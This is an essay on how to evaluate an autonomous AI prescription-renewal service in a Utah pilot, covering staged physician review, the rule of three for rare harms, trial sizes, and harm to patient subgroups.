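Autonomy should increase in stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three stages for an AI that renews prescriptions. Physicians first approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and finally check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that in the second stage the company behind the AI checks only 10% of cases.

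The state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses "safety benchmarks", but the letter does not define them. The letter asks the medical board to look at how often physicians agree with the AI and how often the AI refers cases to them. Neither rate measures how patients fared, so each stage needs its own comparison of outcomes.

### Ruling out a rare harm

Suppose each case has a probability p of causing severe harm. The chance of seeing no such harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

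(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

| Cases without severe harm | Highest plausible rate of severe harm |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients, while Medical Economics (2026) reports 250 renewals in each drug class. Even if physicians found no errors in 250 renewals for one class, an error rate as high as 1 in 83 would still be plausible for that class. News From The States reported that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents in the first phase, but physicians were checking every renewal then, so this is weak evidence about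 the safety of unchecked renewals.

To rule out a severe harm rate of 1 in 1,000 in a group that makes up 5% of patients, evaluators need 3,000 cases without severe harm from that group, or about 60,000 cases in all. If one severe harm occurs, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases from the group, so they need about 4,700 cases from the group and 94,000 in all.

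Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such limits leave out what people already know. If earlier evidence is worth 1,000 cases without harm, another 2,000 would be enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The objection is fair when the earlier cases resemble the new ones, but evidence from ordinary patients is worth much less for a group that may react differently.

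The rule also assumes that someone would recognise the harm. A doctor may realise that a renewed drug caused a severe reaction, but cannot easily tell whether it caused a heart attack that the patient might have had anyway. Suppose that without the adviser, 1% of patients go into hospital within 90 days, and that the adviser raises this to 1.1%. This is also one extra harm per 1,000 patients, but a trial would need about 163,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

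### Objections to this much testing

Developers may replace a model before its trial has finished, but the trial doesn't have to start again with each version. A health system can keep randomly assigning some patients to care without the adviser and compare outcomes for each version and for all versions together. The combined result would show whether the developer's updates had been safe so far, but it could not guarantee that the next one would be safe.

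The time needed to collect 60,000 cases also depends on scale. A service that handles 20,000 cases a month would need three months, while a pilot that handles 250 a month would need 20 years. If versions change too quickly for anyone to test them in a small patient group, the hospital can keep full physician review for that group.

Delaying the use of an effective adviser can also lead to deaths it would have prevented. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. The company has an interest in this argument, and automated renewal would not help people who can't afford their drugs.

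Random assignment can reduce the harm from delaying a useful adviser. Suppose an adviser would prevent one death per 1,000 patients in a health system that treats 100,000 a year. Waiting a year for results from elsewhere would lead to 100 preventable deaths. Giving the adviser to a random half of patients during that year would reduce that number to 50, and giving it to all but a random tenth would reduce it to 10. But if the adviser turned out to be harmful, the wider rollout would hurt more people.

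Looking at many groups produces false alarms, but naming a few groups in advance limits the number. A false alarm would return a group to physician review for two months, which may delay some prescriptions, while ignoring a real harm could kill people.

### Whether average gains can justify harm to a few

When nobody can tell which patients an adviser will harm, its average effect is the best guide to whether to use it. If that effect is beneficial, each patient has better odds with the adviser than without it, as far as the doctors can tell. Dawid and Senn's argument applies here, because a hospital that weighted harm more heavily than benefit might withhold the adviser and let more patients die.

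Once a hospital knows which patients a tool harms, it can improve the average outcome by switching the tool off for them. In the invented hospital, the tool prevented 18 deaths among 900 patients and caused ten among the other 100. Using it for everyone saves eight lives, but switching it off for the 100 saves 18, so the hospital cannot defend keeping it on for them by pointing to the eight lives saved. Warfarin guidance already follows this approach by directing doctors to ignore the basic genetic test for patients of African ancestry.

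In many cases, the evidence suggests that a tool harms a group of patients without proving it. The hospital should then act on its best estimate of the tool's effect on that group, after allowing for chance and for the number of groups it examined. It can restore physician review without waiting for statistical significance.

Ignorance is also a weak excuse if the hospital could have found out. A hospital that never records which clinic each patient attended may truly not know whether the adviser is harming one clinic's patients, but it could have kept those records. Even if the average benefit justifies using the adviser today, the hospital should still look for any patients the adviser harms.

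Switching a tool off for one group is not always possible. When a score allocates donated livers, giving a liver to one patient means passing over another, and better evidence about outcomes cannot settle whose claim is stronger.

### Where alerts are a poor guide to advisers

The kidney alert trial is evidence of how a correct tool can do unexpected harm and how an average can hide that harm, but it is weaker evidence of what an autonomous adviser is likely to do wrong. An alert affects patients by prompting or distracting clinicians, while a system that renews a prescription itself may never interrupt anyone, so the deaths in the trial do not imply that such a system would cause similar harm.

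An adviser can also ask questions. A sepsis alert based on vital signs cannot detect heart failure, but an adviser could ask about it before recommending fluids. It might therefore recognise when the usual treatment is dangerous and change its advice, helping a group of patients that a fixed rule would harm.

Advisers that adapt to patients carry a further risk, because their advice depends on what patients say. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 exam cases with simulated patients. The models' accuracy in ordinary conversations was within 6 points of their accuracy on the written cases, but it fell markedly when the simulated patients held biased beliefs about their illness. If real patients' beliefs have the same effect, the patients most at risk may be those who are confidently wrong about their symptoms, and hospital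 records do not identify them.
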